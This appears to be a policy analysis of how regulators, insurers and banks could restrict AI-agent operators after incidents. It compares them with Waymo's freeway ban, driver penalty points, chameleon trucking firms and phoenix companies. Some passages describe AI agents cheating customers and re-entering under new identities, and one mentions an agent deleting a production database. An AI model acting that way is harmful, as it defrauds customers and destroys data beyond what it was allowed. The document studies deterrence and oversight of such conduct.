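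The notice carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's briefing, it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some merit in the idea that keeping score is enough to motivate such a company, but thought the consequences of the score were what mattered.

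The DMV needs to count a fleet's violations per mile, rather than apply the limits it would use for one person. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025, about as far as 1,700 people would drive in that time at 13,000 miles a year each. If each of those people got one ticket a decade, together they would get about 170 a year. A limit designed for one driver would therefore take a fleet off the road even if its cars drove much better than people do. The DMV can calculate a rate per mile because companies now report their mileage every quarter.

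A single notice can also reveal a problem that affects a whole fleet. If an autonomous car runs a red light because of a software fault, every car running that version may have the same fault, whereas the police learn little about other drivers when one person runs a red light.

### Waymo and the freeways

The DMV has already used its new powers against Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

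On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers commercial rides and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

No one was hurt on Route 101 and the cars hit nothing, as Waymo told Paoletto (2026) for *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV acted because the construction workers could have been hurt, whereas a premium based on claims would not have changed.

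The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen intrusions into closed work zones, and it resumed freeway rides later in the year.

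The earlier corrections evidently didn't work well enough. A regulator that lifts a restriction because a company describes a plausible repair risks the same outcome, so it should ask to see the repair tested in the situation that caused the incident. The DMV now wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By 18 November, the DMV had given no timeline for ending the ban.

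Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to rely on Waymo's agreement or suspend a driverless service that provides more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The new rules let it act within a week and leave most of the service running. The order had effects beyond California, as Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

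Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, the ban would prevent some crashes but cause others by moving passengers into cars driven by people, and the DMV can't easily see the crashes it causes. However, the 82% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave in freeway work zones, where they had a known fault.

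### Penalty points for drivers

Many countries already restrict drivers' permissions based on their records. In Britain an ordinary speeding offence adds three points to a driver's licence, and a driver who collects 12 within three years is normally banned for at least six months. France instead starts experienced drivers with 12 points and deducts points for offences. Many countries give new drivers a smaller allowance, and some let drivers recover points by taking a course.

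A ban at a fixed limit makes each offence more costly than the last. Suppose a six-month ban would cost a driver £6,000, and the police catch that driver speeding once every ten years on average. Assuming that no points expire over the next three years, one more offence has these effects:

| Points before the offence | Chance of a ban without it | Chance of a ban with it | Expected cost of the offence |
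|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.4% | £20 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.7% | £200 |
| 6 | 3.7% | 25.9% | £1,330 |
| 9 | 25.9% | 100% | £4,440 |

The threat of a ban hardly affects someone with a clean licence, but it gives a driver with nine points a strong reason to slow down or drive less. Measuring this response requires comparing the same driver at different times, as Abbring and colleagues did with accidents. For operators of agents, several small restrictions would spread the incentive more evenly than one large one, because an operator that would lose a little freedom after a first incident has a reason to be careful from the start.

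Points systems seem to reduce accidents. Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, reviewed 26 studies and estimated that the systems reduced deaths by 10% and other injuries by 9%.

But the improvement may not last. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, describes a meta-analysis of 24 estimates from different countries, in which crashes, deaths and serious injuries fell by 15–20%. On average, the effect disappeared in less than 18 months. An 18% reduction that lasted 18 months and then vanished would average about 5% over five years.

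SWOV thinks the probable explanation is that the authorities can't keep up the necessary enforcement. Drivers may expect the police to catch them more often when a new system starts, then learn from experience that little has changed. Operators of agents could learn the same thing if nobody checked their logs. A regulator should therefore judge its restrictions by their results in the third year as well as the first. The same caution applies to the staff dismissals at brokerage firms in the first year of FINRA's rule.

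### Doctors with several malpractice claims

Medical boards have long had a range of sanctions to choose from, and a few doctors account for much of the recorded harm in medicine. *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) studied 480,894 American doctors and the 68,956 malpractice claims paid on their behalf from 2003 to 2015. Of these doctors, 89% had no paid claims, and the 2.3% with two or more accounted for 38.9% of all paid claims.

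Luck can't explain how many doctors had repeated claims. If claims had fallen on doctors at random, about 4,500 of them would have had two or more, and probably none would have had five. In fact 10,841 had two or more, and 449 had at least five. Some of the difference is due to specialty. Surgeons are sued more often than most doctors, so a board would need to compare them with other surgeons. Studdert told The Hospitalist, a medical publication, that one claim is a fairly weak sign of a quality problem, while several paid claims within a short time are a strong one. This supports a mild first step and much firmer ones afterwards.

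Of doctors with five or more malpractice claims, 92.8% kept practising, though their odds of leaving medicine were 45% higher than those of doctors with none. Those who stayed treated 11% fewer Medicare patients than doctors without claims. They were no more likely to move to another area, probably because hospitals can see their claims in a national database.

But their odds of moving into solo practice were about 2.4 times as high. Some may have moved because a hospital or group dropped them or imposed burdensome conditions. Michelle Mello, one of the researchers, warns in Stanford Law School's *Examining Physicians with Multiple Malpractice Claims* that poor work by solo practitioners may be harder to detect and report. If one organisation restricts a doctor and others don't, the doctor may end up working where colleagues are least likely to notice mistakes.

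Formal discipline doesn't reliably end the problem either. In 2007 Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred found that American doctors whom medical boards had seriously disciplined were far more likely than other doctors to be disciplined in later years. This suggests that a board should keep monitoring a doctor after restoring full permission. It doesn't prove that the sanctions had no effect, because boards discipline the doctors who were already most likely to offend.

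### Restricting software agents

No regulator issues general permits for software agents. The organisations best placed to restrict them are the companies they depend on, such as the developers that host their models and the banks that process their payments. A developer that can only close an operator's account is in the same position as the DMV in 2018, and will probably put up with many small incidents before it cuts off a paying customer. Developers could offer partial access instead.

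An operator's permissions can be cut in at least four ways:

| Restriction | Example | Who could enforce it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The agent can read customer records but not delete them | Whoever controls the records | A list of the agent's access rights and the power to revoke them |
| Lower spending limits | $50 per refund and $60,000 a day | The bank or payment processor | Accounts used only by agents and linked to their operator |
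| More human approval | A person approves every refund above $50 | The operator, with outside checks | A log of each decision and tests of the reviewers |
| Fewer customers | No new customers for three months | The regulator or the model's host | Customer lists and usage figures from every host |

Taking away a tool works best when the incident involved one specific power. An agent without the right to delete production databases could not have caused the loss at PocketOS. But removing the agent's "delete" function achieves little if the agent can also run commands on a computer, because it may be able to delete the same files that way. The database's owner should withdraw the agent's access right, so that the database rejects the command however the agent sends it.

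A spending limit caps the loss from a fault that nobody notices overnight. The refund agent in the earlier example pays out $40 million a year, or about $110,000 a day. A daily limit of $120,000 would barely affect its normal work. After an incident, the bank could lower the limit to $60,000, which would halve the most the agent could lose in a day and leave staff to handle the remaining refunds. The limit has to cover all the operator's accounts together, or the operator could get around it by opening another account. A spending limit does nothing about harm that involves no payment, such as a leak of private data.

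Having a person approve refunds is the closest equivalent to putting a driver back in the car. The refund agent handles about 5,500 refunds a day, and at one minute each, checking all of them would take around 90 hours a day. If only a tenth were above $50, checking those would take about nine hours, which one or two people could manage.

Reviewers who see hundreds of correct refunds may start approving everything. An auditor can test for this by planting some wrong refunds among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The auditor can also measure how long reviewers spend on each decision, since two seconds is too short to check a customer's history.

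Requiring approval also produces evidence about whether the operator has fixed the fault. Each refund a reviewer rejects is a mistake the agent would have made alone. If wrong refunds fall from 50 a week to two after a repair, and reviewers still catch the ones planted to test them, the operator has a good argument for lifting the restriction. Waymo's freeway tests with specialists at the wheel could provide the same kind of evidence.

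Limiting the number of customers protects people the agent hasn't reached yet, but existing customers still face the same fault. It also slows the collection of evidence. Suppose a small operator with the average rate of 10 incidents per million tasks has to cut its work to 50,000 tasks a year. It would expect one incident every two years. Even with no improvement, it would have about a 60% chance of a year without incidents, so a regulator that lifted the limit after one such year would often be rewarding luck.

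The model's host can see how much an operator uses its own models but not a competitor's. An operator can escape the host's restriction by switching to another host or running a model on its own computers, much as a doctor can by moving into solo practice. Restrictions on payments and access rights are harder to escape, because the bank's limit and the database's permissions apply whichever model the agent uses.

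California's driverless-car rules allow emergency officials to send companies an electronic message marking an area as closed, and each company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. In an emergency, a payment network or a hospital could similarly send a signal telling agents to stop using its systems. Operators would have to build their agents to receive the signal, and the network or hospital would need a way to block any agent that ignored it.

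## Escaping a bad record through a new entity, and how records are made to follow the operator

An operator can leave a bad record behind by closing and reopening as a new company, called a successor entity, which starts with no recorded incidents. This is easier for an operator of software agents than for most firms because the operator rents its model and can copy its instructions, tools and customer list in an afternoon.

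If an operator can escape its record by setting up a new company, the cost of doing so limits how much any record-based penalty can deter it. Suppose a bad record adds $90,000 a year to an operator's premium for three years, or $270,000 in total, while a new company would cost $20,000 to set up and would pay the average premium. The surcharge then deters the operator no more than a $20,000 fine would, and raising the surcharge doesn't change this.

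An operator can also split its work among several companies before anything goes wrong, so that its record has less effect on its premiums. The operator in the earlier example, with 3.6 million refund tasks and twice the average incident rate, would pay 1.9 times the average premium. If it spread the same tasks across 36 companies, each company's record would have a credibility of only 0.2, and together they would pay about 1.2 times the average.

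### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

In the 1990s, traders on online auction sites could escape a bad record by registering again with a new email address. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much a market loses when people can change names freely.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

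When names are permanent, punishing only those who have just cheated is enough to keep everyone cooperating. If players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could deter this by all refusing to cooperate after anyone cheats, but then a single malicious player, or one person pressing the wrong key, would end cooperation across the whole market.

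In the arrangement that survives, newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cooperate with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who must accept it. This makes an established name worth just enough more than a new one to outweigh the gain from cheating once. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are rare, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the group loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better.

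In real markets, the dues for newcomers are milder. Sellers on eBay waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people trading game cards expected the newcomer to send a card first. For a new operator of agents, the dues could be a higher first premium, a larger deposit or tighter limits on what its agents may do.

An explicit entry fee wastes less because somebody receives the money, but it is hard to set one fee that suits everyone. Suppose wealthy players mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee then has to be above 100 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds gains only about 10 from taking part, and so stays away. Similarly, a $20,000 entry fee for operators of agents could keep out a two-person start-up without deterring a company that saves $1 million by cutting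 corners.

### When cheating and starting again pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, applied this reasoning to markets where AI agents sell services and handle customers' money. The agent in their model pursues its own profit, so the model also describes an operator deciding how to run one. In each period the operator can cheat its customers and start again, or carry on honestly:

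$$\text{cheating} = (\theta - \kappa^S)v - \kappa^R$$

$$\text{honest work} = fv - a\kappa^S v - c(q)$$

- v is the volume of business that customers entrust to the operator in one period. It grows with the operator's rating and with the length of its track record. Each is measured from 0 to 1, so the largest possible volume is v(1,1).
- θ is the share of that volume the operator could take.
- κS is the stake, meaning collateral set as a share of volume, which the operator loses if it cheats.
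- κR is the fixed cost of re-entering the market, such as setting up a new identity and finding customers.
- f is the fee for honest work, as a share of volume.
- a is the cost of tying up each dollar of stake for one period.
- c(q) is the cost of doing work of quality q.

If the operator thinks only about the current period, and c(q) is ignored, cheating doesn't pay at any volume once the stake is above

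$$\frac{\theta - f - \kappa^R / v(1,1)}{1 - a}$$

Suppose the operator could take half of the volume (θ = 0.5), earns a 5% fee (f = 0.05) and pays 2% to tie up its stake (a = 0.02). If re-entry is free, the threshold is 0.45/0.98, or about 46% of volume. If re-entry costs 20% of the largest volume, the threshold falls to 0.25/0.98, or about 26%. For an operator handling $100,000, the two choices balance as follows:

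| | Free re-entry | Re-entry costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $45,918 | $25,510 |
| Money taken by cheating | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Gain after losing the stake and re-entering | $4,082 | $4,490 |
| Honest fees, less the cost of the stake | $4,082 | $4,490 |

Each dollar added to the cost of re-entry therefore replaces about a dollar of collateral. The reduction is proportionally smaller for large operators because the re-entry cost is fixed. For an operator handling $1 million, a $20,000 re-entry cost lowers the necessary stake only from 46% to 44%.

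The threshold is too low in some realistic cases. If doing the work properly costs 3% of volume and re-entry is free, the stake has to be 49%. The model also assumes that a cheat always loses the stake. If cheats lost it only half the time, the stake would have to be about 94%.

However, an honest operator also keeps its future income, which the one-period calculation leaves out and Gatta and colleagues include in a second version of the model. In one of their settings, an operator can take 70% of volume, earns a 6% fee and pays 3% to tie up its stake. Re-entry costs 5% of the largest volume, and a new identity attracts only 1% of it. Income in the next period is worth 90% of the same income now. Their formula is exact when records never change and nearly exact when they change very slowly.

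With no stake, an operator at the largest volume, say $100,000, can expect future fees worth $60,000 today if it stays honest. If it cheats, it gains $70,000, pays $5,000 to re-enter, and earns about $500 from its small new business. It cheats because that leaves it about $5,500 better off. A stake of 8% is enough to make cheating unprofitable, whereas the one-period threshold would be 61%.

An operator in the same market that handles $30,000 has no reason to cheat, even without a stake, because its future fees are worth $18,000 and cheating would bring it about $16,500. The better-known operator is more tempted because customers trust it with more money, while re-entry costs both the same. In this version of the model, with no stake, a better reputation increases the temptation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), where β is the value today of a dollar earned next period. Here the operator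 could take 70 cents of each dollar of volume, more than the 60 cents of fees that dollar would eventually earn. If the fee were 8%, the future fees would be worth 80 cents, and a better reputation would reduce the temptation.

Conduct-based collateral normally falls as an operator's record improves. But an operator with an excellent record may have the most to gain from a single large fraud, so its collateral should fall as a share of the money it handles only if the expected future income it would lose is large enough to deter fraud in place of the collateral.

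Gatta and colleagues also found that a larger stake leads honest operators to put less effort into their work, because the stake costs money on every dollar of business and so makes a good reputation less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it. They found that cheating is generally less attractive when the market makes a cheat start from nothing than when it lets the cheat keep part of its old track record.

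The model covers deliberate theft and was not fitted to data from real markets. A careless operator gains by saving money on precautions, and it may go years without an incident. After an incident, though, the operator faces the same choice as a thief, which is to live with the record or pay κR to escape it.

### Trucking companies that come back

American trucking shows how often firms do this. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives each interstate trucking or bus company a number and records its crashes, inspections and fines under that number. A company with a bad record can apply for a new number. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Federal investigators found that the bus company was a "chameleon carrier", the industry's term for a company that takes a new identity to escape its record. FMCSA had ordered the company off the road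 under its previous identity two months before the crash.

Some bus companies have reopened under new names with little effort to hide the connection. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 20 bus companies that were probably old ones under new names. One, in California, operated from a shop that still had the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter. According to GAO, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had shut down the old company for not paying a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations.

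GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) estimated how many new motor carriers were old ones escaping a bad record. GAO compared the names, addresses, phone numbers and other details of about 326,000 companies that registered from 2005 to 2010 with those in all earlier registrations. It flagged any new company that closely matched an old one with a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating.

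They flagged 5,640 companies, or 1.7% of the total. The annual number rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010, but about two-thirds of that increase came from growth in registrations. By the end of 2010, 18% of the flagged companies had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of the others. The flagged companies' crashes killed 217 people and injured 3,561.

Part of that threefold difference may not reflect worse driving. GAO compared companies without adjusting for miles driven, and didn't remove companies that had registered but never operated. Thousands of new applicants leave the industry soon after applying, so the group behind the 6% figure includes many companies that had little chance to crash. An insurer would want the rate per mile before charging flagged companies three times as much.

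A match can also be innocent, because owners restart companies after a divorce, a death or a move, and unrelated firms sometimes choose the same name. GAO found that old companies with a motive to hide were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, roughly half of the 5,640 were probably trying to escape a record. The method would have missed owners who changed every detail on the form.

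The fine for evading the rules was only $200 to $500 for a first violation, although FMCSA could also make the new company pay the old one's fines and could sometimes impose larger penalties. If an owner started a new company to escape a $5,000 fine and would owe that fine plus $500 if caught, the owner would come out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught was above 91%, even before counting the value of a clean record.

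After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began checking every application from bus companies and household movers before letting them operate. Of 5,777 applicants up to May 2011, it approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, while 594 withdrew. Another 527 movers, more than a sixth of all movers that applied, changed their applications to freight, which FMCSA didn't check. Officials believed that some did this to avoid the checks. The number of rejections isn't a count of chameleons, because FMCSA also rejected applicants that didn't answer its questions or were unfit for other reasons.

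Checking before entry helps because an applicant has to show that it is fit, whereas FMCSA has to prove that a company already operating is the old one under a new identity. In 2012 it was unclear whether federal or state law governed that question, so investigators gathered evidence to satisfy both. Later that year, FMCSA adopted a federal procedure for combining the records of linked companies. According to GAO, it began testing a version of the auditors' matching method in June 2013 and extended its checks to all new applicants in February 2016.

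The problem has persisted despite those changes. Congress is considering two bills, the SAFE and REVOKE Acts, that take different approaches to detecting repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, 2026). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain registration numbers (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). In six months, the Transportation Department's watchdog referred only 20 trucking and bus cases of all kinds for prosecution, including cases involving reincarnated companies (Garner-Bunch, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*, 2026).

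Matching also depends on up-to-date records, because an old phone number or address in the database can hide a link to a new company. Companies must update their records every two years, but in September 2026 FMCSA paused enforcement for updates due on or after 1 June while it fixed problems with its new registration system (Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026)).

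### Payroll taxes and phoenix companies

American states set each employer's unemployment tax partly by how many of its former workers have claimed benefits, which is a form of experience rating. Some employers escaped a high rate by moving their staff on paper to a new company, or to a small business they had bought because its rate was low. For example, suppose an employer with 200 workers pays 5.4% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages. Moving them to a new company that pays 2.7% would save $37,800 a year, for little more than the cost of the paperwork.

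In a 2003 GAO survey of the state officials who run the tax, fourteen states reported finding specific cases of the practice in the previous three years, with losses of more than $120 million. The true losses were probably larger, because states could report only the cases they had found and many officials thought their laws were too weak to stop it.

In Australia and Britain, the usual concern is a company that runs up debts, goes into liquidation and passes its business cheaply to a new company with the same owners. Australians call this illegal phoenix activity. In 2018 the accounting firm PwC estimated for the Australian government that it had cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. PwC estimated the unpaid debts of companies that the tax office's risk model had flagged as possible phoenixes. The range is wide mostly because suppliers' losses are uncertain. Some of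 these companies would have failed anyway, so the estimate is not the amount that better enforcement would save.

Britain's tax authority estimates that it lost at least £500 million to the practice in 2022–23. Directors can be banned for it, but bans are too rare to be likely to deter many people. The National Audit Office found that of the more than 6,000 directors disqualified from 2018–19 to 2023–24, only seven were disqualified for this reason.

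### Making the record follow the owner

A 2004 federal law requires American states to transfer an employer's unemployment-tax record to a new company if the two have substantially the same ownership, management or control. States must also refuse to transfer a low rate to someone who bought a business mainly to get it, and must penalise people who knowingly break these rules.

A state that shows common control doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to avoid tax. This makes the rule much easier to apply than one aimed only at companies created to escape a bad record. It is also fairer to someone who restarts a company for a good reason, since the new company gets the old record and no further penalty. States can also find hidden links by looking for groups of workers who move together from one employer's account to another. An insurer of agent operators could look for customers, access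 credentials and instructions that move together from one operator to another.

Insurers that cover workplace injuries also combine the records of companies with the same majority owner, which keeps owners from escaping a bad record by splitting a business. But owners can get around a fixed ownership threshold by staying just below it or putting shares in a relative's name. Testing who actually controls the business catches more of these arrangements but takes more investigation.

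Under a 1977 federal law, a company can't get a new permit for surface coal mining while it owns or controls a mine with an uncorrected violation. Regulators check applicants against a national database of owners and violations. Unlike a permanent ban, the block rewards repairs, because it ends when the owner corrects the violation or agrees to a plan to correct it.

The coal rule also shows why it matters which way a regulator traces ownership. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the law covered violations at mines the applicant owned or controlled, but not violations by those who owned or controlled the applicant. Suppose a parent company has a subsidiary with an abandoned, polluting mine. The regulator can refuse the parent a new permit because of that mine, but if the parent sets up a second subsidiary to apply, the regulator can't refuse on that ground, because the second subsidiary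 doesn't own the first. A rule for operators of agents would need to cover everyone who controls the applicant and everything else those people control.

Other measures attach to individuals, as an owner's personal promise to repay a surety does. British courts can ban people from being company directors for up to 15 years. Directors of a company that went into insolvent liquidation also generally can't run another with a similar name for five years. The name rule protects customers who might confuse the two companies, but an operator whose customers never see its name can choose a different one. FINRA counts a brokerage's staff who came from expelled firms, which can reveal that an expelled firm has reopened with the same people, even if the owners are new.

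Successor liability lets a victim recover from the new company. A company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on its debts, but American courts commonly make exceptions if the sale was fraudulent or if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller. This helps the supplier whose records an agent deleted, if it can find the new company and afford the lawsuit. It does little for the insurer, which needs to know that the two companies are linked before it sets the premium.

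These measures work best when applied as an operator enters the market. An insurer could ask every new operator who controls it, which earlier operators those people controlled, and where its agents, customers and access rights came from. If an answer is false, the insurer should be able to charge the premium it would have charged had it known the truth, plus a penalty. It should still pay the operator's victims and then recover the money from the owner, because refusing to pay would punish the victims.

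### What honest newcomers pay

If nobody can tell returning operators from real newcomers, all of them have to pay for the returning operators' higher risk. In the earlier example of careful and careless operators, a new operator has a 3.6% chance of an incident each year, and one that has just had an incident has a 6.4% chance. If 20 operators reopen after incidents for every 100 real newcomers, the average chance is about 4.1%. A fair single premium for the whole group would then be 13% higher than one for the real newcomers alone.

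The trucking figures suggest a smaller effect. The flagged companies made up only 1.7% of new applicants, so they raised the share of all new companies that had a severe crash from 5.9% to 6.1%. An insurer could cover the extra crashes by charging every new company about 3% more. But the surcharge wouldn't prevent those crashes, and an owner with a bad record would gladly pay it to escape that record.

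Honest newcomers bear most of the cost of an entry deposit large enough to deter returning owners. Suppose 1,000 new operators each deposit $20,000, and their cost of capital is 10% a year. Together, the deposits cost them $2 million a year. If 17 of the operators are returning after incidents, as the trucking share would suggest, the total comes to almost $118,000 a year for each operator the deposit is meant to deter.

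A regulator could instead ask for the deposit only from newcomers that match an earlier operator with a bad record. If it flagged 2% of applicants, the annual cost would fall to $40,000. Operators that disguised their details would avoid being flagged, so the regulator would need to check the identities of the people in control. These checks cost money and take time. FMCSA's took from a few weeks to more than two months, a long delay for a start-up with little cash.

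Limiting a newcomer's activity may be the best form of dues when its agents handle money. A new operator might handle at most $10,000 at a time in its first months, then more as its record grows. The cap limits how much a dishonest operator can take, and one that returns under a new name has to start again at the lowest limit. It also delays revenue for honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick found slow starts less efficient than making newcomers transfer something to established players, but their model didn't include people outside the game whose savings the players could lose.

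These costs would be lower if honest newcomers could prove that they were new. An owner who has never run agents could give the insurer a verified identity and get the ordinary new-operator premium. The insurer would charge any owner who refused to verify their identity as if they were returning from a bad record.

### What ties an agent to a person

The connection is usually the operator's account with a developer, which has a payment method and a contact attached. Some developers also check identity documents. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to some of its advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. That slows down an operator that wants new accounts, but still allows about four a year for each person willing to lend a document.

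A verified account also helps only the developer that holds it, because developers don't share a common conduct record. An operator that runs its own model has no such account. Even when investigators trace an agent to an account, an insurer still has to find out who controls the account.

Cryptography can identify an agent without identifying anyone responsible for it. An agent's software generates a pair of keys and signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the messages all came from the same source. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) presents the fact that this requires no government approval or human sponsor as an advantage. Xu also points out that an agent can't be sued or meaningfully fined, and proposes that agents use their reputations as collateral, with lasting public records of misconduct.

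A reputation cannot compensate victims, and its value as a deterrent is limited by how hard it is to replace. Even a lasting record of misconduct stays with the old key, and the operator can generate a new key in less than a second.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, has the same gap. It sets up three public registries. The first gives each agent an identity token and records the blockchain address that controls it. The second stores customer feedback, and the third stores evidence from outside checks. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, which shows that two actions came from the same registered agent, from an economic identity, which connects the agent to someone who can be held to account. The standard provides only a protocol identity.

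Owners can also sell tokens of this type. A buyer could acquire an agent's good record and use it to attract customers, much as American employers bought small businesses for their low tax rates. A registry could prevent this by giving earlier feedback less weight whenever control of the token changes, but it would have to detect sales in which the owner hands over the private key.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to give people permanent names without revealing who they are. An issuer checks each person's identity and grants only one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given area of activity. The cryptography works like an envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant writes a new name on a letter and seals it in the envelope, and the issuer signs the outside, which marks the letter too. The applicant can then prove that the name is genuine, but not even the issuer knows who holds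 it. People can still take part under ordinary identifiers, but others will distrust them.

For operators of agents, the issuer would have to certify the people who control a company, because one person can set up any number of companies. Some governments have begun to build parts of such a system, though without the anonymity. Australian company directors need an identification number that stays with them for life, and new British directors have had to verify their identities since November 2025. In March 2025, the United States instead exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to the Treasury.

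How much anonymity to allow depends on the penalty. Insurers and banks can use a private identifier to carry a premium or a spending limit from one company to the next, because they only need to know that the same person is behind both. But a victim seeking damages needs to know whom to sue. The issuer of the identifier could hold the operator's real name and release it on a court's order, though operators would then have to trust the issuer to keep it secret otherwise.

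The issuer also has to decide how widely one identifier applies. If refund agents and purchasing agents have separate identifiers, an operator that has harmed customers with one can start with a clean record on the other. With a single identifier for every kind of agent, a mistake in a small experiment will stay on its owner's record in unrelated businesses, where it may be of little use in predicting risk. The insurer could keep one identifier but give an incident more weight when the new agent has similar powers to the one that caused it.

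## Automatic rules or case-by-case decisions

A regulator that can cap an agent's spending or limit an operator's customers still has to decide when to do it. It can follow a fixed formula, let officials judge each case, or do something in between:

| Approach | How terms change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | The record alone sets the result | American workers' compensation factors, the French scale for drivers, the Basel multiplier where regulators apply it |
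| Formula with a rebuttable presumption | The record sets a result that the firm can try to overturn | FINRA's restricted deposits, Britain's 12-point driving ban |
| Guided discretion | Officials choose from a published list or weigh stated factors | California's limits on driverless cars, the EPA's treatment of repeat polluters |
| Free discretion | The decision-maker may act or do nothing | Sureties, developers that suspend customers, the states' action against OpenAI |

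The practical difference is that if nobody makes a decision, a formula or a presumption still tightens the operator's terms, while discretion leaves them unchanged.

### Why officials hesitate

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, costing the US deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), regulators had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, has since told its examiners to consider tougher action when a bank leaves a problem uncorrected. Under that instruction, examiners would have had to consider tougher action against Signature as early as 2019, but they could still have decided not to act.

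Officials have understandable reasons to delay closing a bank or suspending an agent. Doing so upsets customers at once, while the benefit is avoiding a loss that might never have happened. Operators can anticipate this hesitation, so the threat of suspension deters them less if it depends on an official's decision than if it is automatic.

Officials also differ in strictness. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that banks report more bad loans under federal examiners. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. Lobbying may matter too. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement against banks that lobbied, even though those banks were riskier. A Cato Institute research brief says this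 fits the theory that industries capture their regulators, but adds that some banks may lobby partly to exchange information.

A formula gives lobbyists fewer chances to influence the outcome after an incident. They can still try to influence whoever writes the formula, or ask for an exception, which a large firm is more likely to get.

### What a formula misses

A formula leaves out whatever its designers didn't measure. It might suspend an agent that books hospital transport for dialysis patients as readily as one that writes advertisements. An official would probably notice that patients could die if the first agent were suspended.

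Fixed thresholds also encourage manipulation, as when a brokerage firm settles a claim for just under $15,000 to stay below the cutoff. And a formula can penalize many careful operators, because they usually far outnumber careless ones.

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 operators, of which 500 are careless. Over three years, a careless operator has one recorded incident on average. A careful one has 0.1, partly through bad luck and partly because investigators sometimes blame the wrong firm. Half of the careless operators' incidents are serious, compared with a tenth of the careful operators' incidents. If incidents strike independently, four possible rules would give these results:

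| What triggers a sanction | Careless operators sanctioned | Careful operators sanctioned | Share of sanctioned operators who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 316 | 904 | 74% |
| Two incidents | 132 | 44 | 25% |
| One serious incident | 197 | 95 | 32% |
| One serious incident or any two | 224 | 130 | 37% |

If a single incident triggers a sanction, about three in four sanctions fall on careful operators, even though a careless operator is ten times as likely to have an incident in a given week. Requiring two incidents spares almost all careful operators but misses 368 of the 500 careless ones. It is also slow, because a careless operator takes six years on average to have its second incident.

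Grading by severity catches more careless operators than requiring two incidents, and it allows a sanction after the first serious incident. But it works only if serious incidents indicate carelessness. If half of the careful operators' incidents were serious too, the third rule would sanction 463 careful operators, who would make up 70% of those sanctioned.

The two-incident rule has a similar weakness. A careful operator could have two incidents in one afternoon because of one faulty model update, so the regulator would have to count incidents with the same cause as a single incident.

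### Prompt corrective action

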